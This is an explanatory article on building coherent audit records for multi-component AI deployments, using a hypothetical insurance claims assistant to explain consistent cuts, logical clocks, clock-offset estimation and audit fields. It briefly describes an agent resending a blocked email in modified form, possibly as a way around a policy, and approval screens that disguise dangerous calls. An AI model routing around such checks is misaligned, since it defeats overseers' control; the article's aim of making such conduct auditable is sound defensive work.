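# Keeping a coherent record of an AI deployment made of many components

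## The parts of an AI deployment and why their logs do not add up

An AI deployment is an AI model in use, together with the software that connects it to its users and to other systems. A language model only turns text into more text. Other programs pass it the user's question, look up documents for it and carry out the actions it proposes, and these programs often run on different machines with different owners. Each separately running program is a component of the deployment, and each keeps its own log or none at all. After a wrong payment or a complaint, somebody has to combine those logs into an account of the whole system. Even if every log is accurate, the combined account may describe a situation that never existed. Computer scientists explained why in the 1970s and 1980s, when they studied networks of ordinary computers, and their explanation also applies to AI deployments.

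### One claim, seven components

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system, the claims assistant, to settle small claims without a human handler. The insurer is the deployer, the party that uses the system for its own purposes, and it runs a gateway, a harness and a document index. A provider supplies the model and runs two copies of it, along with a cache. A third firm runs the payment server.

A policyholder writes that a burst pipe has ruined a carpet and asks for 400 euros. The message reaches the gateway, which checks who is calling, gives the request a number and passes it to the harness. The harness is the code that sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls, which are requests in the model's output for another program to do something. Usually the harness also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) audited sixteen software frameworks for building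 such systems and found that in all of them the harness was the only component that wrote the record. For this claim, the harness queries the document index, which holds the insurer's policies as searchable passages, and gets back the clause on water damage. It combines the clause with the customer's message and the assistant's standing instructions, and sends them to the provider as a prompt.

There the prompt goes to one of two replicas, which are running copies of the same model that share the traffic. The insurer does not choose the replica and may never learn which one answered. Every prompt from the claims assistant opens with the same pages of standing instructions. To avoid reprocessing them each time, the provider keeps a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) for text the model has already processed. The replica takes what it can from the cache and computes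 the rest. Its reply contains a tool call to pay the policyholder 400 euros. The harness checks the amount against its limit and sends an order to the payment server, which moves the money and returns a confirmation.

Each step in this story is an event, one thing that happened in one component. A log is a list of events. State is what a component holds at a given moment, and it often has to be inferred from the log. For example, the payment server's log lists payments, while its state includes the balance left after them.

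| Component | Run by | State it holds | What its log typically contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Insurer | Open connections, routing rules | Time of arrival, caller, request number, success or failure |
| Harness | Insurer | The conversation so far, tool calls still without an answer | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their results |
| Document index | Insurer | Searchable passages of the current policies | Queries, sometimes the passages returned |
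| Replicas A and B | Model provider | The model's parameters, requests in progress | Request number, model version, length of text, duration |
| Prefix cache | Model provider | Keys and values for recent prompts | Often nothing for a single request |
| Payment server | Payment firm | Balances, orders not yet carried out | Orders, payments, confirmations |

Two logs include the payment order, but none includes the contents of the prefix cache at the moment of the reply. When two logs cover the same text, they don't both need to keep a copy. The insurer and the provider can each log a hash of the prompt, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and later compare hashes to confirm that they mean the same prompt. The hashes will differ if the provider's software adds even a single space before computing its hash.

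To follow one claim through all this, engineers use a trace, which is a record of one request's events across components, linked by shared identifiers. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has separate numbers for the whole workflow, the current task and the task that called it. A reader can follow these numbers from the payment back to the claim. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a trace in older web services reconstructs the path of a request from server to server, but a trace for a system like the claims assistant should reconstruct the path of a decision, including the passages, policy checks and tool calls that led to the payment.

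A trace has limits even when every firm cooperates. It leaves out events outside the request, such as an update to the document index a second earlier. It also breaks wherever a component drops the identifiers. If the payment firm files the order under its own number and discards the insurer's, nothing in the payment log links the order to the claim. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticises designs in which each layer of a system emits its own stream of logs, because no single record holds the full decision.

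### Reading the logs one after another

Suppose all the identifiers are in place and someone only wants to know what state the system was in at about noon. The following times come from an imaginary perfect clock that no component has access to.

| Perfect clock | Harness log | Payment server log |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59:50 | 1. Claim arrives | |
| 11:59:52 | 2. Policy clause arrives | |
| 11:59:59 | 3. Model's reply arrives | |
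| 12:00:02 | 4. Harness sends order for 400 euros | |
| 12:00:03 | | 1. Order arrives |
| 12:00:04 | | 2. Server pays 400 euros |
| 12:00:06 | | 3. Server sends confirmation |
| 12:00:07 | 5. Confirmation arrives | |

A collector, a program that gathers logs, reads the harness log at 12:00:00 and the payment server's log at 12:00:05. It gets the first three lines of the harness log and the first two lines of the server's. Together, they show the server receiving a payment order that the harness never sent. Both logs are accurate, but an investigator who trusted the combination could reasonably suspect an intruder with direct access to the payment server.

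Suppose the collector instead reads the payment server's log at 12:00:00 and the harness log at 12:00:05. The harness log then shows that an order was sent, and the payment server's log has no trace of it. This is a possible state, because the order really was in transit between 12:00:02 and 12:00:03. But the two logs are consistent only by chance. If the payment server had confirmed the order within a second, the harness log would have contained a confirmation that the server had not yet sent when its log was read. That combination would be as impossible as the one from the first reading, so always reading the payment server first does not solve the problem.

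Automatic monitors can make the same mistake. In *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe three servers that send one another requests, and a monitor that checks for deadlock, a standstill in which each server waits for another. The monitor asks every server which requests it has received and not yet answered. From the replies it concludes that server 1 is waiting for server 3, server 3 for server 2 and server 2 for server 1, and it reports a deadlock. The report is false, because server 3's reply included a request that server 1 sent only after giving its own reply. Babaoğlu and Marzullo call this a ghost deadlock, and add that asking more often makes the monitor's information more recent but does not make it consistent.

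Ignoring messages in transit causes a second kind of error. *Distributed Snapshots*, by Chandy and Lamport, gives the example of two programs that pass a single token back and forth. A collector that records the first program while it holds the token, and the connection just after the token has left, counts two tokens. If it instead records the connection before the token leaves and both programs while the token is in transit, it counts none. If the token were the 400 euros, the record would show either 800 euros or nothing. A sound snapshot therefore includes the states of all components and the messages travelling between them. Chandy and Lamport's method obtains one by sending marker messages along every connection while the system keeps running.

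### Happened-before and the consistent cut

One can tell that the first reading is impossible without consulting any clock, because an order cannot arrive unless somebody has sent it. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, a paper of 1978, built a definition of order on this fact alone. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

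1. *a* and *b* occur in the same component, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*: if *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*, then *a* → *b*.

Two events *a* and *b* are concurrent if neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a*. In the claims assistant, the arrival of the policy clause happened before the payment, because a chain runs from the arrival through the harness and the order to the payment. Suppose that in the same few seconds replica B cleared some old entries from the prefix cache while handling another customer's request. If no chain of messages connects the clearing and the payment in either direction, the two are concurrent, and the messages can't be used to determine which came first.

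Happened-before is also limited to showing that one event could have influenced another. Babaoğlu and Marzullo point out that cause and effect are certain only between the sending of a message and the receipt of that same message. The clause arrived before the payment, but this order does not establish that the clause was the reason for the payment.

A cut consists of each log from its beginning up to some line. A cut *C* is consistent if it includes everything that happened before each event in it, so if *e* is in *C* and *e′* → *e*, then *e′* is in *C*. For logs, it is enough to check that every message recorded as received in the cut is also recorded as sent in it.

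The harness log above has five lines and the payment log has three. A cut can also stop before the first line of either log, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to cut the pair, of which only nine are consistent. A consistent cut can include payment lines only if it includes line 4 of the harness log, and it can include line 5 of the harness log only if it includes all three payment lines. The collector's first reading was inconsistent because it took two payment lines but only three harness lines, while its second took four harness lines and no payment lines, which is consistent.

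Having every component save its state at exactly 12:00:00 does not solve the problem, because each component goes by its own clock. Suppose the harness's clock is right and the payment server's is four seconds behind. The harness saves its state at noon, before sending the order. The server saves its state four seconds later, after the order has arrived. The combined record again shows an order that was received but never sent. Sorting the log entries by timestamp also fails, because the server stamps the arrival 11:59:59, three seconds before the harness's stamp for the sending.

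A clock error can produce this reversal whenever it exceeds the travel time of the message, and between machines in the same building that may be less than a thousandth of a second. Lamport puts the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at about one part in a million, which comes to nearly a tenth of a second a day until something corrects it. Better synchronisation shrinks the problem but leaves some error, so without a shared clock "the state at noon" has no exact meaning that the components themselves could establish. (Lamport's logical clocks, which number events in an order that respects happened-before, avoid physical time altogether.)

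Babaoğlu and Marzullo propose using a consistent cut in place of an instant, so that events fall before or after the cut as they would fall before or after noon. Chandy and Lamport acknowledge that the system may never have been in the state that a consistent cut describes, though it could have been, given the same messages. That is enough for many questions. For example, if the cut shows that the server paid 400 euros, the server did pay them.

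### What the record is for

How much of this matters depends on who will read the record. An engineer at the insurer who wants to know why the assistant paid 400 euros instead of 300 trusts her own firm's logs and can ask a colleague about a gap, so a trace is often enough for her. Dai and colleagues gave three language models the harness's records of software-repair runs and asked what fault each run had addressed. The models named the fault in 91, 74 and 81 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the finished code. Those runs were small coding tasks, and the records of an insurance claim that passes through three firms are likely to be harder to read.

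If the claims assistant has overpaid two hundred customers in a week, the investigator needs to know the state of components that no single trace covers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging actions, handoffs and changes of state, with identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical running instances. For the claims assistant, this might extend to distinguishing replica A from replica B. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says the record should link the approved version of the model to a particular deployment, with the time, the place and the version of the application that called the model. The investigator may also start months after the incident and see only part of the evidence.

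The hardest reader to satisfy is an outsider, such as a regulator or a court, to whom the insurer must prove that the assistant kept to the rules. This reader has reason to doubt whoever wrote the record. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each record, the best of their model readers noticed about half of the alterations. A record that serves the engineer very well can therefore prove almost nothing to the regulator.

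A coherent record is ordered, taken along a consistent cut, complete for its purpose and checkable. An ordered record respects the happened-before relation and leaves concurrent events unranked where nothing establishes which came first. The consistent-cut condition applies to every statement about the state of the whole system, even one as simple as "no payments outstanding at noon".

Nobody can record everything, so a record can only be complete for a particular purpose. Suppose the insurer requires a human to approve any payment above 300 euros. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the record cannot settle whether the system complied, however many other events it lists. If the log omits approvals, an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the 400-euro payment complied. The missing entry may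 also be an action that was blocked. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then sends a modified version with human approval. Without the blocked attempt and the approval in the record, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a way around the policy.

A record is checkable if someone who was not there can test it against something its writer did not write. A seal, such as a chain of hashes over the log, shows only that nobody has changed the record since it was sealed, not that the entries were true or complete to begin with. Dai and colleagues found such omissions by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejected some of the model's replies, for instance when a reply contained several tool calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model.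 Each of those records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because their test environment kept a second record of the traffic, outside the harness.

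## Deciding what each component must record

A reader can find a gap in a log only by comparing the log with a second record or with a list of what it should contain. The list must be written before the system runs, because a component can't log what it has already discarded. A record can be complete only for a particular purpose, so the list should start from the questions readers will ask.

### From questions to fields

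Suppose someone asks why the claims assistant paid 400 euros for the carpet. The answer depends on the prompt, which the harness assembles from a template, so the harness is the natural component to log the template's version and the finished text. The prompt also contains a policy clause retrieved by a search. Logging only the search query would not be enough to recover that clause, because the same query will return different wording if the insurer revises its policies next month. The index therefore has to log the version of each passage it returns.

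Answering other questions requires recording other fields. The model's sampling settings control how much chance affects the choice of each word, so they help determine whether it would give the same answer again. Whether the payment followed the rules depends on checks and approvals that may never appear in the conversation.

| What to record | Component | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
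| Version of the prompt template, and the assembled prompt | Harness | Which text did the model work from? |
| Model version and replica | Replica | Which model answered, and which copy of it? |
| Sampling settings | Harness (as sent), replica (as applied) | How much could chance have changed the reply? |
| Retrieved passages with document versions | Document index | Did the assistant use the policy then in force? |
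| Tool arguments and results | Harness, payment server | What did the assistant order, and what happened? |
| Filter decisions, with the rule and its version | Gateway, harness | Which checks ran, and with what outcome? |
| Approvals | Harness | Did a person agree to this payment beforehand? |
| Refusals, with the reason | Harness | Did the model or a filter decline the request? |
| Retries, with the number of the attempt | Harness, gateway | Did the insurer order one payment or two? |
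| Start and end of each phase | Every component | Did a step not happen, or did nobody record it? |

Two components log the sampling settings and the tool calls because their records may differ. If the harness requested one setting and the provider's software applied another, a reader would have to compare both logs to find the mismatch. Every entry also needs identifiers that link it to the claim.

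Much of this changes rarely, so the harness need not copy it into every entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* treats prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules as versioned items, and logs each configuration change as an event. An entry for a single claim then needs only the version numbers. Tool definitions are easy to forget, but the model reads a description of the payment tool before using it. If the payment firm changed the unit in that description from euros to cents, the model could order the wrong sum even though the insurer had changed nothing. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents (models that act through tools), keeps a hash of each tool's description, taken at approval. Its gateway between agents and tools logs every call and the decision to allow or block it.

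The entry for an approval should record the text on the approver's screen, the actual arguments of the call, and whether a person or a timer gave the approval. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show a harmless phrase such as "Update customer record" for a call that directly alters a production database. It also describes requests that are approved automatically when nobody answers in time.

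The same paper describes a case in which the traces of one attack are scattered across the separate logs of 45 agents. The case is probably constructed, since its timeline uses placeholder names and the paper's method relied on generative AI to propose some 1,700 threats from descriptions of systems, with an expert then reviewing the threats. It illustrates why separate logs need common identifiers, but it is not evidence that such an attack has happened.

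### Developer logs and audit evidence

Programmers usually write logging code to find faults in their own programs. For *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues examined 85 GitHub projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. They found 2,937 logging statements and classified a sample of 340 by hand. Of these, 249 (73.2 per cent) logged no metrics, only debugging messages and other general information. Another 48 logged training settings, 17 the model's performance and 15 its weights, and the purpose of the last 11 was unclear. No category was for measures of fairness, privacy or explainability.

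The study covered machine-learning projects in general, not deployed assistants. Its main category is broad enough to include lines an auditor would want, such as "payment order sent", which contains no metric. The figures therefore indicate what programmers tend to have in mind when they write a log more than how much evidence the logs lack.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* distinguishes audit records from logs in four ways. Audit records follow one fixed schema, whereas programmers choose the wording of log lines. The system writes an audit record for every decision, whichever path the code takes. A reader can detect whether a record was later altered. An auditor who has only some of the records can still work out limits on what the system did.

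Each evidence record in this design has six parts: the chain of people and programs that delegated the authority, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, a report from each enforcement point on whether it carried the decision out, identifiers that link related records, and a cryptographic seal. According to the paper, an auditor can run the recorded inputs through the policy again and get the same decision. But the decision procedure also reads the session state, which the record does not include. Suppose the insurer forbids a second payment to the same customer on the same day. A re-run without the list of earlier payments might allow a payment that the original check blocked. The harness should therefore log everything a check read, along with the check's result.

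The fourth ground is the most ambitious. If all money leaves through the payment server, its log alone is enough to establish the most the assistant could have paid out, even if the insurer has lost the harness log. This works only if no payment can bypass the server. The paper argues for this from its design, without a formal proof, and tests only the core of its policy engine.

### Five conditions for an audit

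In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues ask what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict. The verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part corresponds to a condition the record must meet, and each condition has two metrics.

Suppose, for example, that four actions matter in the carpet claim: the index query, the model call, the approval and the payment order. The harness logs all but the approval. It keeps one of the three fields needed to reconstruct the query, two of the four for the model call and all three for the payment. The insurer's two rules are to pay only the policyholder and to get a human's approval for any payment above 300 euros.

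| Condition | Metrics | Carpet claim |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; average share of needed fields per recorded action | 3 of 4; 61 per cent |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record; total size of the missing ones | 4 of 5; one step |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules the record can decide; delay between a violation and its detection | 1 of 2 |
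| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain | 3 of 4 |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 (none) to 3 (signed); time needed to verify it | Level 2, if hashes link the entries |

The 61 per cent is the average of 1/3, 2/4 and 3/3. Both metrics in the first row are necessary, because a log that records every tool call but no arguments would score 100 per cent on the first and close to zero on the second. To count as auditable, a run must meet the thresholds that the deployer sets for the seven metrics other than detection delay, chain length and verification time.

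Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and no threshold below 100 per cent is safe on its own. The claims assistant has recorded three quarters of the relevant actions, but the one it missed is the one a regulator would ask about. Most of the metrics are also hard to calculate in practice, because they compare the record with what really happened, which an auditor needs the record to find out. The insurer can calculate them for test claims that it stages itself, because it knows every step. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five conditions on a single deployed system.

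### A rule that the record cannot decide

The approval rule scores badly for the reason given in the paper's Proposition 1. Let π be a rule that a program could check, and let *F* be the set of fields needed to check it. Let *S* be the steps that could supply those fields, in this case payments and approvals. If some field in *F* is missing from the record of every step in *S*, the result of π is ⊥ (undecidable) rather than "comply" or "violate".

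For the rule on payments above 300 euros, *F* contains at least the amount, the approval decision, the payment that decision refers to, and whether the decision came before the payment. The harness log and the payment server's log both record the amount, 400 euros. The harness received the model's reply at 11:59:59 and sent the payment order at 12:00:02. Nobody programmed any component to log approvals.

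The logs contain no approval, but an auditor can't tell from them whether a violation occurred, however carefully they are analyzed. The logs would be the same if a claims handler had clicked "approve" during those three seconds, if a manager had approved the payment in a separate program, or if nobody had approved it.

The proof is short. Deciding π requires that the fields recovered from all the steps in *S* together include everything in *F*, and one field is missing from every step. Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result. It is useful in design because the insurer can run the test on paper before the first claim arrives. The insurer lists its rules, writes down the fields each one needs, and checks that at least one component logs each field in an entry that identifies the payment it belongs to.

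The proposition gives only a necessary condition. If the insurer made two hundred payments above 300 euros and logged the approval of only one, the approval field occurs in the record, but an auditor still can't tell whether the other 199 payments complied. The auditor should therefore apply the test to each payment separately. This also avoids raising a false alarm about a payment of 250 euros, which complies whatever the approval field contains. The proposition covers only rules that a program can check. It doesn't cover a rule such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", because deciding whether that rule was followed takes judgement, whatever fields are recorded.

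The remedy is a field that always has a value: "approved", "refused" or "not requested". An auditor who sees "not requested" next to a payment of 400 euros can establish the violation. Other things that did not happen also need an explicit record. *MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, logs the policy decision that prevented a tool call, so a reader does not have to guess why the call is missing.

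The record can also omit whole phases. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage metric cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest markers at the start and end of each phase. In the claims assistant, the harness could record start and end markers for an approval phase on every claim, even those that need no approval. A claim with neither marker would then point to a logging fault, and a start marker without an end marker would point to a crash or a request still waiting for an answer.

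### What it costs to record before acting

The harness needs two log entries for each payment, one recording the intention before it sends the payment and one recording the result. If it logs a payment only after the server has confirmed it, a crash before the entry is written leaves a payment missing from the harness log. If it logs only before sending, a crash may leave an entry for a payment that was never sent. The first entry also lets another program check the payment before any money moves.

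Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built such a checkpoint, *AEGIS*. It intercepts each tool call, looks for signs of risk, applies the deployer's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It logs the tool's name, arguments and output together with the decision, in signed entries linked by hashes. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the reported median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for 5% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 1%. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so a customer would not notice the delay.

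The record probably accounts for very little of that delay, since the 8.3 milliseconds also include a network round trip and the checks themselves. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds similar checks into an operating system, reports that a hash-chained audit record takes 0.73 microseconds, less than a ten-thousandth of that delay. The two systems are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that speed is a poor reason for leaving a field out.

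False alarms may be a bigger burden. In the same tests, the checkpoint stopped all 48 prepared attacks but wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an insurer with 10,000 payments a day would have to clear about 120 false alarms daily. The two papers share authors, and nobody outside the group has yet confirmed the figures. The checkpoint also identifies the program that made a call more reliably than it identifies the chain of requests that led to the call.

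### Full text, hashes and references

Storage is a bigger problem than delay, and recording a hash instead of the full text can reduce it. Suppose the standing instructions take up 50 kilobytes and the assistant handles 10,000 claims a day. Storing a full copy with every claim would take 500 megabytes a day, whereas storing a 32-byte hash would take about a third of a megabyte. The insurer still has to keep one full copy of each version, because nobody can recover the text from its hash. If the last copy is lost, the hash can only show whether a text found elsewhere matches.

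Privacy is the other reason to store less. The prompts contain whatever customers write about their homes, health and money, and a complete log would duplicate all of it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes that the widely readable log hold hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people may open. For links between firms, it suggests that one firm keep a signed reference to an entry in the other's log, along with a few harmless fields such as the model's version. The payment firm could then confirm that an order matches an entry in the insurer's log without seeing the customer's letter.

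Hashes protect long texts better than short ones. Anyone with a laptop can hash all 100,000 amounts between one cent and 1,000 euros and compare the results with the log. Appending a secret random value to the amount before hashing prevents this, but the insurer must keep that value for as long as it wants to be able to prove the amount.

Proposition 1 also applies to hashed fields, because a field that exists only as a hash is missing for a reader who cannot open the full text. If the harness logs a hash of the approval form, the insurer's staff can decide whether the payment complied, but an outside auditor with only the hashes cannot. Every intended auditor should therefore be able to read the fields that rules depend on, such as amounts, decisions, versions and identifiers, while letters and prompts can be recorded as a hash and a reference. This division will not suit every rule, since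 an auditor checking whether 400 euros was within the policy's limit needs the clause itself. Nian and colleagues list redaction, restricted access and cryptographic commitments as possible ways to reconcile detailed records with data-protection law, but say they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

### Recovering what nobody logged

Sometimes only the output survives, for instance when somebody pastes a report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can still tell which agent wrote which part. The method has to be in place before the text is written, because each agent needs a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it chooses. An auditor with the list of keys slides a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a boundary where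 the best match changes.

In the first experiment, four to six agents worked together, arranged in a star, a chain or a tree. The method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. Two language models judging from the text alone got at most 32 per cent right. Older watermarking schemes, adapted to the task, reached between 74 and 84 per cent, so the new method is only a modest improvement on this measure. The new method was clearly better at recovering the order of the agents' passages.

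The second experiment used transcripts of failed runs in which annotators had marked the agent at fault. A language model had to name that agent, using three methods of searching the transcript.

| Way of searching | Complete transcript | Names removed | Names removed, then recovered with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

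Accuracy collapses in the middle column almost by definition, since a transcript without names gives the model no agent to name. It does recover in the last column, but an investigator who relied on those results would still blame the wrong agent about three times out of four. Even with the complete transcript, the best search was right only slightly more than half the time. When the researchers instead scrambled the boundaries between messages, the keys raised accuracy from 25–34 per cent to 35–37 per cent.

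The method assumes that every agent cooperates and that nobody tries to forge or remove the signal. Heavy rewriting of the text also gradually destroys the signal. The method would do little for the claims assistant, because a claims handler who clicks "approve" generates no model text that could carry a key. If no component logged the click, the auditor has to look for evidence outside the system, such as the handler's testimony.

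## Putting events from different machines in order

The claims assistant's harness sends a payment order at 12:00:00.100 by its own clock, which is correct. The payment server stamps the order's arrival as 11:59:59.940, 160 milliseconds before it was sent. The order actually took 20 milliseconds to arrive, and the server's clock is 180 milliseconds slow. An order can't arrive before it is sent, so an investigator can tell from the two stamps that the server's clock is at least 160 milliseconds behind the harness's, but can't use them to put an upper limit on the error.

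### Estimating the clock error

The server's reply supplies the missing limit, provided that both sides log it.

| | Event | Clock | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t1* | Harness sends the order | Harness | 12:00:00.100 |
| *t2* | Server receives the order | Server | 11:59:59.940 |
| *t3* | Server sends its reply | Server | 11:59:59.950 |
| *t4* | Harness receives the reply | Harness | 12:00:00.150 |

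The estimated offset of the server's clock from the harness's is

((*t2* − *t1*) + (*t3* − *t4*)) / 2 = (−160 − 200) / 2 = −180 milliseconds.

The difference *t2* − *t1* is the clock offset plus the order's travel time, and *t3* − *t4* is the offset minus the reply's travel time. If the two travel times are equal, they cancel out. If they differ, the estimate is wrong by half the difference. The network round trip took (*t4* − *t1*) − (*t3* − *t2*) = 50 − 10 = 40 milliseconds. At worst, one message took all 40 milliseconds and the other took none, so the error is at most 20 milliseconds, half the round trip. The server's clock was therefore between 160 and 200 milliseconds slow. The Network Time Protocol, which sets the clocks of most computers on the internet, uses the same formula.

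The estimate soon becomes outdated. By Lamport's figure, two crystal clocks drifting in opposite directions move apart by up to 7 milliseconds an hour, or 173 milliseconds a day, so an offset measured at noon is of little use for a payment made at midnight. The insurer can avoid this by logging a new estimate every few minutes and recording every clock reset.

Components can also correct one another's clocks while they run. In Lamport's method, every message carries its sending time. The receiver adds the shortest time a message can take and, if its own clock is behind the result, moves it forward to match. If orders took at least 15 milliseconds to arrive, the payment server would move its clock forward to 12:00:00.115 on receiving this one, which leaves an error of 5 milliseconds. Clocks only move forward, so a component never stamps a later event with an earlier time. Lamport proved that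 the clocks then stay within about *d*(2κτ + ξ) of each other, where *d* is the largest number of hops between any two components, κ is the rate error of the clocks, τ is the longest gap between messages on a connection, and ξ is the unpredictable part of the travel time. For two components that exchange messages every hour, with up to 5 milliseconds of unpredictable delay, the limit is 7.2 + 5 = 12.2 milliseconds.

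Under this method, all the components follow whichever clock is furthest ahead, so they agree with each other but not necessarily with official time. A payment firm also seems unlikely to let a customer's messages set its clock. Between firms, the estimate from four timestamps is more practical because nobody has to change anything.

Clock errors can do more damage when a program applies rules to the timestamps. *Towards Auditable Distributed Systems* (Sorokin, 2022) proposes automatic monitors for a service in which several firms arrange drone flights carrying organs for transplant. One rule forbids a launch request unless there is a booking with an earlier timestamp. Different firms attest to the booking and the launch request, so if the drone operator's clock were slow enough, a legitimate launch would look like a violation. An error of 180 milliseconds would hardly matter there, since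 staff need time to prepare a drone, but it could matter for a payment, which can follow its order within milliseconds. Sorokin lists ordering events without a global clock among the design's open problems.

### Logical clocks

Suppose the policyholder's cancellation reaches the harness at 12:00:00.125, and the server stamps its payment 11:59:59.948. She later complains that the insurer paid her claim after she had withdrawn it. Adding the correction of 180 milliseconds puts the payment at 12:00:00.128, but the margin is 20 milliseconds on either side, so the payment could have come before or after the cancellation.

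Logical clocks number events by the messages between components and ignore the time of day. The table below applies two of them and a hybrid clock to the same events, showing only the harness and the payment server. Before sending the order, the harness had logged four events: the claim's arrival, the policy clause, the model's reply and its intention to pay.

| Event | Own clock | Lamport clock | Vector clock (harness, server) | Hybrid clock |
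|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness sends order | 12:00:00.100 | 5 | (5,0) | 12:00:00.100, 0 |
| Server receives order | 11:59:59.940 | 6 | (5,1) | 12:00:00.100, 1 |
| Server checks balance | 11:59:59.943 | 7 | (5,2) | 12:00:00.100, 2 |
| Server reserves money | 11:59:59.946 | 8 | (5,3) | 12:00:00.100, 3 |
| Server pays 400 euros | 11:59:59.948 | 9 | (5,4) | 12:00:00.100, 4 |
| Cancellation reaches harness | 12:00:00.125 | 6 | (6,0) | 12:00:00.125, 0 |
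| Server sends confirmation | 11:59:59.950 | 10 | (5,5) | 12:00:00.100, 5 |
| Harness receives confirmation | 12:00:00.150 | 11 | (7,5) | 12:00:00.150, 0 |

A Lamport clock is a counter that each component keeps. The component adds one for each new event and attaches the current number to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's number. For example, if the first event in a server's log is the arrival of an order message carrying the number 5, that event gets the number 6. These rules ensure that if event *a* happened before event *b*, *a* has the smaller number.

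A smaller number does not prove that one event influenced another, or even that it came first. The cancellation has the number 6 and the payment has 9, but the server had received no message from the harness about the cancellation when it paid. An investigator can use the numbers only to rule out possible causes. Since 9 is not smaller than 6, the payment did not happen before the cancellation in Lamport's sense, and so could not have caused it. To merge the logs into one list, Lamport sorts events by number and breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the components. Everyone who follows the rule gets the same list, but he acknowledges that its order of concurrent events is somewhat arbitrary.

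Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently proposed vector clocks in the late 1980s. Each component keeps a list of counters, one for every component in the system. It adds one to its own counter for each event and sends the whole list with every message. The receiver updates its list by taking the larger number in each position from the two lists, then adds one to its own counter. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when no number in *a*'s list exceeds the corresponding number in *b*'s and the lists differ.

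The payment has the vector (5,4) and the cancellation has (6,0). The first number is larger in the cancellation and the second is larger in the payment, so the events are concurrent. When the server paid, it had received information about only the harness's first five events. The cancellation was the sixth, so the server did not ignore a cancellation it had received, whatever the exact times were. When the cancellation arrived, the harness had received nothing from the server, so it couldn't have told the policyholder that the money had already gone. This is probably more useful for deciding who was at fault than knowing which event came first by a few milliseconds.

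Vector clocks add more data to each message as the system grows. The claims assistant's seven components would need seven numbers in every message, and a provider that starts and stops hundreds of replicas would need hundreds. If the payment firm discards these numbers, the clocks can't order events that are connected only through its server.

Hybrid logical clocks, which Sandeep Kulkarni, Murat Demirbas and colleagues introduced in 2014, keep timestamps close to the time of day. Each timestamp combines the latest clock time that the component has seen, on its own clock or in a message, with a counter for events that share that time. The payment server's clock reads 11:59:59.940 when the order arrives, but the order carries the time 12:00:00.100. The server adopts the later time and sets the counter to 1. Its own clock is still behind during its next events, so it keeps the same time and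 raises the counter for each one. When the confirmation reaches the harness, the harness's clock is ahead of the time in the message, so the harness uses its own time and resets the counter to 0.

An effect therefore never has an earlier timestamp than its cause, and a timestamp fits in 64 bits however many components there are. As with a Lamport clock, though, an event with an earlier timestamp didn't necessarily cause a later one. The hybrid clock places the payment before the cancellation, while the Lamport clock places the cancellation first. Both orders are compatible with the messages, so neither clock is faulty. A hybrid clock also spreads errors. If one component's clock is an hour fast, its messages will push the other components' timestamps an hour ahead unless the receivers reject times too far in the future.

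### Clocks with stated error bounds

Lamport points out that a clock based only on a system's messages cannot account for influences outside the system. For example, someone might issue a request on one computer and then telephone a friend in another city, who issues a second request on another computer. The second request may get the earlier timestamp because the telephone call is not a message in the system. Lamport suggests either that the caller give the friend the first request's timestamp, so that the friend can ask for a later one, or that the computers use physical clocks accurate enough to prevent the error.

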